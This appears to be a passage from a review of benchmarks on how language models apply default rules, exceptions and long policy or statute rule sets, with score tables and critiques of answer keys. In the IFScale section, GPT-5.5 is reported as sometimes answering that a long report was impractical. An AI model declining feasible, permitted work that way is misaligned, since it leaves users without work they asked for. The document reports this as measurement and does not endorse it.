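Average success at computation fell from 26% on programs with two answer sets to 21% on programs with three, even though any answer set counts as correct. The likely cause is the rules that create several answer sets, such as the loop through `not` in the refund-or-replacement program. Computation scores were more than 20 points lower on programs with such loops than on programs without them. Models produced a correct set for 56.1% of programs with no negation of any kind and 19.4% of programs with negation.

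The models also had trouble detecting missing facts. In verification, they misjudged 39% of the sets from which the researchers had deleted one fact, and rejected 41% of the correct sets. They were better at detecting an altered or added fact.

o3-mini's near-perfect entailment score, which it also achieved in English, is hard to square with its 51.9% on Xiu and Liu's sceptical questions. The rule sets are about equally long. Ren and colleagues' entailment programs have only one answer set, which suggests that multiple extensions are a large part of the problem. But the wording differs too. Ren and colleagues translate `not b` as "there is no evidence that b is true", while Xiu and Liu write "unless".

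Models made opposite errors on the two tests. GPT-4o mini rarely recognized when the answer to Xiu and Liu's sceptical questions was "unknown", but the 14 models in the other study gave that answer 47.2% of the time, though it was correct for only 26.6% of the questions. A model that loses track of a long derivation may well answer "unknown", while one that stops at the first extension will answer too confidently.

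### Proposing the exception in ABD

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) reverses the task by giving the model a default rule and several small "worlds" in which some objects break it, and asking it to write the exception. For example, customers who buy a defective item might normally get a refund, but the records of several branches show customers who didn't. If all of these customers had signed a waiver, adding "unless the customer signed a waiver" repairs the rule in every branch.

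Many different exceptions can be correct. A solver called Z3 checks whether the proposed exception makes the rule hold in every world, and counts how many objects it exempts. The count is needed because an exception that exempts every object would always be valid. Batzoglou compares this count with the smallest number of exceptions that could repair each world separately. It may be impossible for a single formula to reach that minimum in every world, so the comparison is somewhat harsh.

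The 600 problems come in three versions. In one, the model is given all the facts. In the other two, some facts are missing. One of these requires the exception to work for at least one way of filling in the missing facts, and the other requires it to work for every way. These two requirements resemble credulous and sceptical reasoning, but apply to missing facts instead of conflicting rules.

Batzoglou tested 11 models between January and March 2026, using the default reasoning setting where a model had one. He then tried each proposed exception on five new worlds of the same kind.

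| Model | Valid in the worlds shown | Valid in new worlds | Extra exceptions per world shown | Average formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 6.9 |

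GPT-5.4 exempted the fewest objects, but it used long formulas fitted to the particular worlds it had seen. A shop would do the same if it wrote an exception describing each past dispute in detail. Across the models, formulas stayed valid in new worlds 85% of the time if they were no longer than the one Batzoglou had used to build the problem, and 28% of the time if they were longer.

Missing facts made the exceptions less likely to hold in new worlds. Opus 4.6's answers were valid in the worlds shown at least 98% of the time in all three versions. In new worlds, they were valid 87% of the time with all the facts, 51% when one way of filling in the gaps was enough and 49% when every way had to work. Opus 4.6 therefore did almost as badly in the more lenient version with missing facts as in the strictest one, although Batzoglou presents this weakness as typical of the strictest.

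### Answer keys that depend on a convention

Researchers who write such tests must decide which answer is right, and logicians don't always agree. In 1989 Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 problems with the answers that most researchers accepted, so that new formal systems would have a common standard. Elio and Pelletier gave some of these problems to people in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (1993).

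Eighty psychology students answered four types of problem about rules with exceptions. In one problem, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where the Black & Decker drill is. The official answer is the cabinet, because an exception for one drill does not affect another. Overall, 58.5% of the students' answers matched the official ones. The share ranged from 76% when the exception was vague and the objects had little in common to 45% when the students knew exactly how one object broke the rule and that the other was similar.

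The students could also answer "can't tell", and in two of the four problem types they did so more often when deciding what a robot should conclude. In the Nixon diamond, which Elio and Pelletier tested only in a pilot, half of the participants gave a definite answer, although the official answer is that no conclusion follows. That half split evenly between pacifist and hawk, as if each participant had picked one extension.

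These answers were not necessarily mistakes, since the instructions said there were no right or wrong ones. A follow-up, Elio and Pelletier (1996), *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, suggests that people had sensible reasons. In one problem, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a departmental reading room. With no further information, 70% of answers placed a second medical journal in the library. This fell to 45% when both journals were expensive, in daily use and prone to theft, which could explain why *Cardiac News* was kept elsewhere.

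Participants also let a subgroup inherit a default more often for trees and snakes (about 70% of the time) than for human inventions, which included cigarette taxes (about 56%). People may therefore be more cautious with rules like those in laws and policies than the textbook examples about birds suggest.

Several common test items depend on a disputed convention.

| Test item | Expected answer | Convention behind it | Reason for doubt |
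|---|---|---|---|
| Is Nixon a pacifist? | No conclusion | Sceptical reasoning | Half of the pilot participants chose a side |
| One drill is not in the cabinet. Is the other? | Yes | Exceptions for one object don't affect others | People apply the default less often to similar objects |
| Block A breaks one rule and block B another. Does each follow the remaining rule? | Yes | Breaking one rule says nothing about another | Only 44% of the students' own answers agreed |
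| Adults have driving licences and Mary has none. Is she not an adult? | Yes | Defaults also work backwards | Reiter's defaults only work forwards |

Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the models against expert judgments but did not claim that the experts were right. They left six disputed patterns out of their main ranking, including the one with two blocks, but kept the other three items in the table. On the Nixon diamond, the Claude models scored above 80%, while the GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to 100%.

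One of their patterns has the same form as the drill problem: heavy blocks are on the table, block A is not there, and the question is whether block B is. Their models averaged 59% on this pattern, which looks less like a failure given how people answered. On the simplest problem of this type, 63% of the students' answers matched the official one when they answered for themselves, and 76% when they answered for a robot. The formats differed too much for a direct comparison, but a model can lose points on this question because of a doubt that many people share.

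Pelletier and Elio (1997), in *What should default reasoning be, by default?*, object that AI researchers cite human skill at default reasoning to justify their work, but rely on their own intuitions to decide the right answers. The newer tests largely avoid this objection by computing the answers. Xiu and Liu specify sceptical or credulous reasoning and use clingo to find the extensions. Batzoglou's solver accepts any exception that works. In the two more lenient versions of his test, 56.8% of GPT-5.4's valid formulas exempted fewer objects than the formula used to build the problem, so they would have counted as wrong under a fixed answer key.

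Comparing a model's answer with a computed one shows whether the model followed a particular convention, but an ordinary policy rarely states one. For the member with the opened kettle, the most useful reply would be that the rules conflict and someone has to decide. None of these tests measures whether a model would give that reply. Even an answer of "unknown" to Xiu and Liu's sceptical questions doesn't show that a model noticed a conflict, because the label also covers questions that no rule settles.

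## Finding and combining the right rules in a long list

A shop's handbook can get longer in three ways. The owner may add rules that have nothing to do with the kettle, such as ten about gift cards. More rules may be relevant to the same case, as when a member of staff buys the kettle online with a voucher. Or the rules may form a longer chain, where the clerk needs one rule to decide whether a dent counts as a defect, another to decide whether the defect lifts the bar on opened items, and a third to calculate the refund. The dependency depth is the length of the longest such chain. The rule pool is all the rules in the prompt, relevant or not.

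### Irrelevant rules

Because any rule in the handbook might block a refund, the clerk has to check the irrelevant ones too. The best measurements of how irrelevant rules affect a model come from problems with strict rules, which have no exceptions, so they may understate the effect. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems about topics such as food and animals, without changing anything else. The added rules share terms with the relevant ones but never change the answer. Each answer is "true", "false" or "unknown", so guessing would score about 33%.

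| Model | Reasoning | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 76.7% | 50.4% |

Reasoning nearly removed the effect for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but Qwen3-32B lost 26 points even with reasoning on. In one problem it got wrong, a rule stated that perishable food served hot is not sour, and the other premises implied that every item was perishable. Qwen3-32B made that inference when the problem had no irrelevant rules, but with 15 of them, its response instead stated that nothing was known about non-perishable food.

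The extra length of the text hardly mattered. The 20 irrelevant rules add about 600 tokens, and when Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of meaningless filler instead, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by only one point. *Logic Haystacks* (2025) found a similar pattern in older models. It hid relevant statements either among similar statements or among sentences from Paul Graham's essays, and the similar statements made the task much harder. When a problem depended on two statements in a list of 1,024, no model found them more than 20% of the time. The irrelevant rules in a handbook are usually similar to the relevant ones. For example, a rule about returning opened gift cards looks a lot like one about returning opened kettles.

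Irrelevant material also seems to reduce accuracy more when the reasoning is longer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added irrelevant statements to math problems, and the accuracy of Grok-3-Beta's solution steps fell from 43% with one statement to 19% with fifteen. Across the six models tested, accuracy fell more steeply on problems that needed more steps.

### Longer chains of strict rules

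Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models chains of up to 128 strict rules about meaningless names, such as "if X0 then X1" and "if X1 then X2". All seven models that answered without extended reasoning got every 128-step chain right. But the correct answer was always "True", both in this test and in a second one that mixed a four-step chain with irrelevant rules. In a third test, an added statement contradicted a middle link of the chain, so the expected answer was "Indeterminate". Six of the seven models scored 0% on it and the other scored 0.3%, so their results across the three tests were much the same as if they had always answered "True".

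Results from the nine reasoning models are more informative because these models did sometimes answer "Indeterminate". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b correctly answered every 128-step chain it completed, handled 128 irrelevant rules, and recognized 72.5% of the contradictions. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 85% on the longest chains and 52.5% on the contradictions.

The third test most resembles reasoning with exceptions. Under default rules, a fact that blocks one link leaves the final conclusion unsupported, so "True" would also be wrong. However, Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt included no instructions for how to answer when statements conflict.

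The best models can handle fairly long strict chains in Zheng and colleagues' problems, which have three possible answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort stayed about as accurate when the chains grew from 5 to 20 steps and the rules gained more conditions. Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points of accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning lost 13.

### Five relevant rules among 200

In *RuleWeaver* (August 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues tested models on something closer to a real handbook. They extracted simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and had a language model complicate each one in five rounds. For example, a rule requiring consent before someone assigns a contract gained the words "except where the assignment is to an affiliate". The finished rules average 71 words. Each of the 96 test cases is a story of about 750 words, and solving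 it requires five rules from a pool of 200.

The models had to answer a question about the story and cite the rules they used. Another language model graded each answer on nine criteria worth a total of 100 points, with no partial credit within a criterion. When a case's five rules came from the same type of document, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models, with 53.8. When the rules came from different types, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 50.3.

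Yu and colleagues turned reasoning modes off wherever they could, and set Gemini 3.1 Pro's to low. The models could explain themselves in their answers but could not work through the case beforehand. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's accuracy with 20 irrelevant rules was 42 points lower without reasoning than with it. The RuleWeaver scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same models do when they reason first.

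To measure the effect of the rule pool, the researchers gave three models the same cases with only the five relevant rules, with a pool of 100 and with a pool of 200. MiniMax-M2.7 declined most clearly:

| MiniMax-M2.7 | Only the five relevant rules | Pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant rules it cited | 84.8% | 58.5% |
| Cited rules it applied correctly | 56.2% | 45.3% |
| Score for the answer | 40.5 | 25.4 |

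With the larger pool, Kimi-K2.6 also cited far fewer of the relevant rules and scored much lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally declined as well. But finding the rules was the smaller part of MiniMax's problem, because it lost 59.5 of the 100 points with only relevant rules in the prompt and just 15.1 more when the other 195 rules were added.

Depth had a larger effect. The average score across all 11 models fell from 68.1 at a depth of two steps to 40.0 at three and 31.2 at four. Every case has five relevant rules, so the number of relevant rules doesn't explain the decline. The scoring explains some of it, because 28 of the 100 points are for following the reference chain and stating the right intermediate conclusions, which is easier when the chain is very short. But even losing all 28 points would not account for the full decline of 36.9.

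Cases in which no rule depended on another also averaged 68.1, and these are probably the cases with a depth of two. Scores fell to 28.0 when three rules depended on earlier conclusions. Using one conclusion in several later steps made little difference.

The models did worst on rules whose last modification was an exception, applying 34.6% of them correctly, compared with 42.7% for rules that had last gained a conflicting outcome and 40.6% for rules that had last gained a requirement nothing may override. A rule counts as a failure if the model never cited it, and the model may also have misread any of the four earlier modifications in each rule. The 34.6% therefore reflects more than how well models understand "except", though the same complications affect the other two types.

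The researchers also sorted the errors by type. The right-hand column covers only the answers that cited all five relevant rules, a little over a quarter of the total. One answer can contain several errors.

| Error | All answers | Answers citing all five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a relevant rule | 72.2% | none |
| Misapplied a cited rule | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| Mishandled an exception or conflict | 69.5% | 57.0% |
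| Failed to connect the steps | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Got the final conclusion wrong | 64.2% | 66.3% |

Answers that cited all the relevant rules reached a wrong conclusion about as often as the rest. One possible reason is that a model can find all five rules by citing a great many, which also gives it more chances to misapply one. Still, three quarters of these answers failed to connect the steps properly, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed them.

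The automatic grading is reasonably reliable for comparing models. Its scores correlated with human graders' scores at about 0.76 to 0.84, while the human graders' scores correlated with each other at 0.94 or more. But Yu and colleagues don't report how well people do on the task itself, and some of the rules would be hard for anyone to follow after five rounds of complications.

### Agents with real rule documents

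In *RuleTrek*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (October 2026), a partly overlapping group of researchers, tested newer models under more generous conditions. The models worked as agents that could search files and run code for up to 200 steps before answering. The rules come from real documents in six fields, including tax, procurement standards and the manual for the database program PostgreSQL. The facts of each case are spread over files such as spreadsheets and logs. Two annotators with knowledge of the field solved each of the 240 tasks, and the team revised any that were ambiguous or inconsistent.

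A right final answer gets a score from 0 to 100 for the reasoning behind it, and a wrong one gets 0 however good the reasoning was. A model with an average score of 55 has therefore answered at least 55% of the tasks correctly, and probably more.

GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest of the 11 models, at 55.3. When Yuan and colleagues gave it the correct rules and the links between them, its score rose only to 60.4. The other ten models gained between 2.7 and 10.1 points. As in RuleWeaver, most of the difficulty remained even when the models had the right rules.

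The same paper identified the first decisive error in each of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures. In 54.9% of them, the model had found the relevant evidence but chosen the wrong rules. Yet giving it the correct rules recovered only 5.1 of the 44.7 points it had lost. If choosing the rules had been the only obstacle in those tasks, the gain should have been much larger, so many of them must have contained further difficulties that became decisive once the model had the right rules.

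A model can find the right rule and still apply it incorrectly, as one game task shows. In the task, a magical ward protects a character until something triggers it, and then it is used up. Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule but kept treating the ward as active after the first trigger, which made its answer wrong. GPT-6.1-Sol treated the ward as used up and answered correctly.

Scores fell steeply as the number of relevant rules rose. The average over all 11 models was 76.5 for tasks with at most 3 relevant rules and 23.6 for tasks with at least 14. The average also fell from 62.3 for tasks with the shortest chains to 26.4 for those with the longest. Tasks with more rules tend to have longer chains, however, so these figures can't separate the two effects. Scores also depend on the subject, as GPT-6.1-Sol's results show.

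| Field | Average number of relevant rules | Average depth | GPT-6.1-Sol | With the correct rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 3.7 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| Games | 5.6 | 1.8 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 2.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 1.6 | 47.8 | 56.8 |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 2.4 | 26.9 | 43.1 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.9 | 4.1 | 25.5 | 25.2 |

The tax tasks have the second-most rules and the second-longest chains, yet they were by far the easiest for this model. Procurement is the only field where finding the rules was clearly a large part of the problem. Supplying the rules made no difference with PostgreSQL.

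### Thousands of independent instructions

Models do far better when the instructions are unrelated. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 specified words. When all 500 words were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. According to a review in Kutomanov (2026), *Instruction Capacity*, models declined in three ways as the list of words grew: reasoning models such as o3 were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

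Those results were out of date within a year. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that newer models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, had to extend the test to thousands of words before they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half of them at 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip. Some failures on the longest lists had little to do with losing track of the words. GPT-5.5 sometimes replied that such a report was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output budget on reasoning.

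In RuleWeaver, the same GPT-5.5 scored 53.8 out of 100 on cases with five relevant rules. The scoring and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but there are good reasons to expect interacting rules to be harder. Every instruction in IFScale applies, so the model can include "revenue" without checking a condition or knowing whether it has included "customer". To decide about the opened kettle, it has to know whether the kettle is defective. A mistake in IFScale also leaves the other instructions unaffected, so a report that contains 99% of 5,000 words only lacks about 50 of them, but overlooking a single clearance rule can reverse the answer to a refund question. Arize cautions that including words is only a stand-in for following instructions in general.

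Even independent instructions become harder to follow as a model has to apply them more often. Kutomanov tested the simplest form of the task, in which each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when it had to make replacements throughout the text.

Other tests with more varied instructions found much lower limits. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva gave 14 models up to 12 requirements for a single text and found that they became unreliable beyond five or six. Compliance fell 2.4 times as fast for requirements about how parts of the text relate to each other as for requirements about individual words, although the former were not harder on their own. This fits the idea that interaction makes rules difficult to follow.

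Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls as instructions accumulate. Vasileva found that failing one requirement hardly affected the chance of failing another, so many small, separate risks add up. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) attribute much of the decline to tension between instructions, which becomes more likely as the list grows. Both explanations can be true for different lists, and a policy full of exceptions is closer to the lists Elder and colleagues describe.

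### Order and position in the text

Changing the order of premises can change a model's answer, even though it doesn't change what follows from them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken swapped the two premises in some of their default-reasoning problems. On chained defaults, Code Llama 13B's score rose from 0% to about 80% when the statement about the individual came first, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling a set of arguments raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. These are all older models.

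Wording may explain some of the apparent effect of order. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two effects using lists of facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob". Shuffling the facts changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the shuffled facts in the equivalent form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort.

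Reasoning also helped here. On lists of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's accuracy in the original wording rose from 77.1% with reasoning off to 99.9% at high effort. With 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% in the original wording but only 65.0% in the equivalent wording. The task is easier than its length suggests, because the questions concern the first and last person in line, and a single fact about either is enough to answer. The task also has no exceptions, so these results can't show that shuffling a policy's rules would be harmless.

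No single place in a long list of instructions is safest for an important exception, because the effect of position varies with the model and the length of the list. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early items more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. In IFScale, models from 2025 neglected late instructions most noticeably when the list had 150 to 200 items. With several hundred, errors were spread evenly over the list.

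A rule's distance from what it governs may matter more than its place in a list. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) put an identically worded rule about text parameters in different parts of a technical document and measured how often the output complied.

| Where the rule appeared | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 19% |
| In a paragraph at the end | 23% |
| In the relevant table row | 42% |
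| In both places | 34% |

Putting the rule in a paragraph at the end was barely better than leaving it out, and stating it twice was worse than stating it once in the right place. The experiment covered only one rule and 31 test items, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other documents. But many policies put their exceptions in a separate section at the end, as a shop might do with its rule on clearance items.

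## Tests on statutes and company policies, and the errors found in them

Researchers invented most of the rules in the tests described so far, or had a model complicate real ones. Actual statutes and company policies add definitions, dates and arithmetic, and a mistake in any of these can make an answer wrong. Test writers can make mistakes too, and *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, November 2026) reported faults in nine tests of this kind, some large enough to change what the scores mean.

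Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme began this line of work in 2020 with SARA, a set of questions on US tax law. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) added airline baggage fees and basketball trades. Two larger tests followed. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, January 2026) covers bankruptcy law, and *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) covers four areas of law and policy.

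| Test | Source of the rules | Rule text in the prompt | Problems | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | Nine sections of the US tax code | About 6,100 tokens | 376 | A tax amount, or whether a statement follows |
| RuleArena | American Airlines, the NBA, US tax forms | Up to 20,000 tokens | 816 | An amount, or the deal that breaks the rules |
| OpenExempt | Federal and state bankruptcy exemptions | Statutes of several jurisdictions | 9,765 | Exemptions, amounts or a full plan |
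| DeonticBench | Tax, baggage, housing and immigration rules | About 400 to 6,100 tokens on average | 6,232 | An amount, or one of two labels |

### A widow's tax bill in SARA

SARA has 100 questions about how much tax someone owes and 276 about whether a statement follows from the law and the facts. Its creators wrote the cases by hand and encoded the statutes in Prolog, a logic programming language, to compute the answers.

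In one case, Alice's husband Harold died in February 2016. She still keeps up the family home, where she lives with their son, born in 2000. In 2017 she had an income of $236,422 and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. Her tax for 2017 takes several steps:

1. A widow no longer counts as married, but for two years after the death she can use the rates for married couples if she keeps a home for a dependent child and has not remarried. Alice qualifies.
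2. The standard deduction and the exemptions for Alice and her son come to $10,000, which leaves a taxable income of $226,422.
3. The tax on that income is $35,928.50 plus 36% of everything above $140,000, or $67,040.42.
4. As an employer, Alice also owes 6% of the $30,072 she paid in wages, or $1,804.32.
5. The total is $68,844.74, and the answer key gives $68,844.

One SARA case doesn't mention whether Alice has remarried. SARA uses negation as failure, which means an exception is assumed not to apply unless the facts prove that it does. A model that gives no answer because this fact is missing therefore gets no credit.

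### Baggage fees, basketball trades and tax returns

RuleArena gives the model much more text. Each prompt contains all the rules for one subject, and the model has to calculate the cost of a trip with baggage, identify the team and the deal that break the NBA's rules, or work out a tax bill. Zhou and colleagues wrote programs that compute the answers for baggage and tax. People familiar with the NBA's rules wrote the basketball cases.

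The table shows accuracy on the easiest and hardest of three levels. The models wrote out their reasoning but saw no worked example.

| Model | Baggage, easiest / hardest | Basketball, easiest / hardest | Tax, easiest / hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% / 0% | 40% / 24% | 42% / 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% / 1% | 38% / 28% | 32% / 0% |
| o1-preview | 54% / 21% | 44% / 24% | 72% / 19% |

The scores of these 2024 models are only of historical interest, but they show how small errors add up. On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o applied 91% of the relevant rules and got about 95% of its calculations with them right. It still got none of the 100 totals right, because one missed rule or wrong calculation is enough to make a total wrong.

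Models mostly overlooked conditional rules, such as the charge for an oversized bag, which many passengers never have to pay. They also overlooked rules about how to combine other rules. In one example, a bag incurred a $200 fee for its weight and a $30 fee for its size. Only the higher fee applied under the policy, but the model added the two and got $230. Models made the most calculation errors on rules that required combining earlier results.

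The basketball results are less reliable on this point. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check each response against a list of rules, and Xiao and Cai found that nine rules in the answer key were missing from that list. The scoring program therefore counted these rules as overlooked in 46 of the 216 cases, whatever the model wrote. RuleArena reports that, on average, models applied a basketball rule in 31% of the cases that needed it, but this figure is too low by an unknown amount.

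The baggage policy also doesn't specify which bags count as free when a passenger is entitled to some free bags. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) handles this by always choosing the cheapest option. The choice matters because a free bag in first class can weigh up to 70 pounds before a surcharge applies, while a paid one can weigh only 50. In a case Xiao and Cai worked through, the trip costs $1,019 if the second and third items are free, and $949 if the second and fifth are. The answer key uses the lower figure, which a traveler would also prefer, but a model that takes the bags in order hasn't broken any stated rule. With one worked example in the prompt, o1-preview's accuracy on the hardest baggage problems rose from 21% to 46%, and part of that gain may have come from the example showing which convention the key uses.

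### Bankruptcy cases that differ in one detail

People who file for bankruptcy in the US can protect some of their property from creditors, such as up to $4,450 of the value of a car. For the OpenExempt test, legal experts encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states, and labeled more than 500 belongings with the exemptions that fit them. A program combines these into cases and computes the answers. It can change one detail at a time, so the results show what makes a case hard.

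Servantez and colleagues split the work into five tasks: deciding which jurisdictions' exemptions a person can use, matching exemptions to belongings, giving the maximum amount for each match, finding the smallest total that must stay unprotected, and writing out the best plan. They tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 without giving them worked examples.

The choice of jurisdiction follows a default with exceptions. A person filing for bankruptcy normally uses the exemptions of the state where they have lived for the previous 730 days. Someone who moved during that period uses those of the state where they spent most of the 180 days before the period began. Either person can choose the federal exemptions instead, unless the state forbids it. In one case, Luis moved to Pennsylvania in 2020 and to Arizona in February 2024, then filed in July 2024. The 180 days fall in the first half of 2022,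 when he lived in Pennsylvania, so he can use Pennsylvania's exemptions or the federal ones, but not Arizona's.

The six reasoning models had F1 scores of 0.99 or 1.00 on this task with one past home, and between 0.85 and 0.89 with three. Scores fell most sharply with a fourth home, to between 0.69 and 0.74, and changed little with a fifth.

Servantez and colleagues interpret this as a threshold at which reasoning about time breaks down. However, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either lack a reasoning mode or come from a cheaper range, scored in the same narrow band when there were four homes. It is odd that nine models from four companies did equally well on this task when they differ widely on others. They may all miscount the days in the same cases, but an unstated convention in the answer key would also make their scores similar, and Xiao and Cai did not check this task.

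Errors in finding the jurisdictions carry over into later tasks. In a series of cases with six belongings and four homes, GPT-5 scored 0.71 at matching exemptions to belongings when it had to find the jurisdictions itself, and 0.98 when the prompt supplied them.

Two other changes had a large effect on the final task, writing the best plan. One was changing the number of belongings, which compete for the same allowances. The other was adding people's opinions or legally irrelevant facts, such as the debtor's name appearing on a savings account that belongs to a nephew.

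The published F1 scores for this task in these series all match 2a/(1 + a), where a is a whole percentage. This is the F1 score when precision is 1 and recall is a, so a is presumably the share of the 100 cases that a model solved. The table gives a instead of F1 because F1 makes the drops look smaller.

| Model | 2 belongings | 8 belongings | No extra text | Irrelevant facts | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
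| GPT-5 | 90 | 84 | 73 | 36 | 59 |
| o3 | 99 | 82 | 78 | 8 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 85 | 77 | 47 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66 | 33 | 44 | 18 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 10 | 43 | 30 | 14 |

The three best models still performed well when cases involved more belongings, while GPT-4.1 solved almost none. Irrelevant facts worsened the performance of every model in the table, especially o3.

The same irrelevant facts lowered scores much less when the task was only to find the smallest unprotected total. o3's F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.76. Finding that total requires leaving out the nephew's account, so o3 usually recognized that the account didn't count. Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can ignore irrelevant facts in simple tasks but not in complex ones. A difference in how the two tasks are scored could also explain part of the gap. A plan has an entry for each belonging, and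 a model might list the nephew's account without claiming anything for it. Servantez and colleagues describe how they match names and check limits, but not how they score such an entry.

### DeonticBench and its 251 hard cases

DeonticBench is named after deontic reasoning, reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. It combines SARA, RuleArena's baggage cases, 5,314 questions on state housing law and 242 immigration appeals. In the appeals, the model reads the law and a summary of the facts and predicts whether the appeals office accepted or dismissed the case. "Accepted" includes cases that the office only sent back for another decision, for instance because of a procedural error.

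Dou and colleagues score the models on 251 hard cases. To find them, they had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempt every problem twice by writing a Prolog program. They selected cases where at least one of the six attempts failed, and people then removed the ambiguous ones. The headline score of 44.4% on SARA amounts comes from a model that wrote a program for a solver to run, whereas the table shows results for direct answers. The first two columns give accuracy, and the others give F1 averaged over the two possible labels, on a scale of 0 to 100.

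| Model | SARA amounts | Baggage | SARA statements | Immigration | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5% | 37.8% | 59.5 | 52.6 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 28.4% | 54.0 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 29.9% | 25.8 | 58.3 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2% | 6.2% | 70.0 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 8.4% | 0.9% | 68.4 | 51.8 | 24.9 |

Some of these scores are below chance. Claude's 7.2 on immigration may be due to the format of its answers, since any answer the scoring program can't parse counts as wrong. The housing scores are harder to explain, because all eight general-purpose models in the study scored between 17 and 32 on yes-or-no questions.

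Dou and colleagues selected questions that models missed, which probably brought in more wrong or debatable labels, because good models tend to miss questions with such labels. People reviewed the candidates, but labels can be hard to judge. One of the paper's housing examples, which may or may not be among the hard cases, asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. The statute gives both district and municipal courts jurisdiction, and adds that the municipal court is a proper place to start where the district court is not operative. The official answer is "yes", but a reader who takes the district court as the default and the municipal court as the exception would reasonably answer "no". Xiao and Cai left out the housing questions, which make up 85% of DeonticBench.

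Dou and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not consistently raise accuracy on the 35 hard SARA amounts, and sometimes lowered it. With so few cases, the 95% intervals extend about 15 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate benefit. This result is much weaker evidence than the comparisons in earlier sections where reasoning raised scores by 40 points or more.

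Training helped with some subjects but not others. Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on reference programs for the other cases, then tried methods that reward better programs. The best score for direct answers on immigration rose from 36.1 to 55.8. Accuracy on SARA amounts never exceeded 10%, with or without programs. On baggage, direct answers stayed below 1% correct, but the programs the model wrote after seeing worked examples improved from 15.9% to 60.4% correct.

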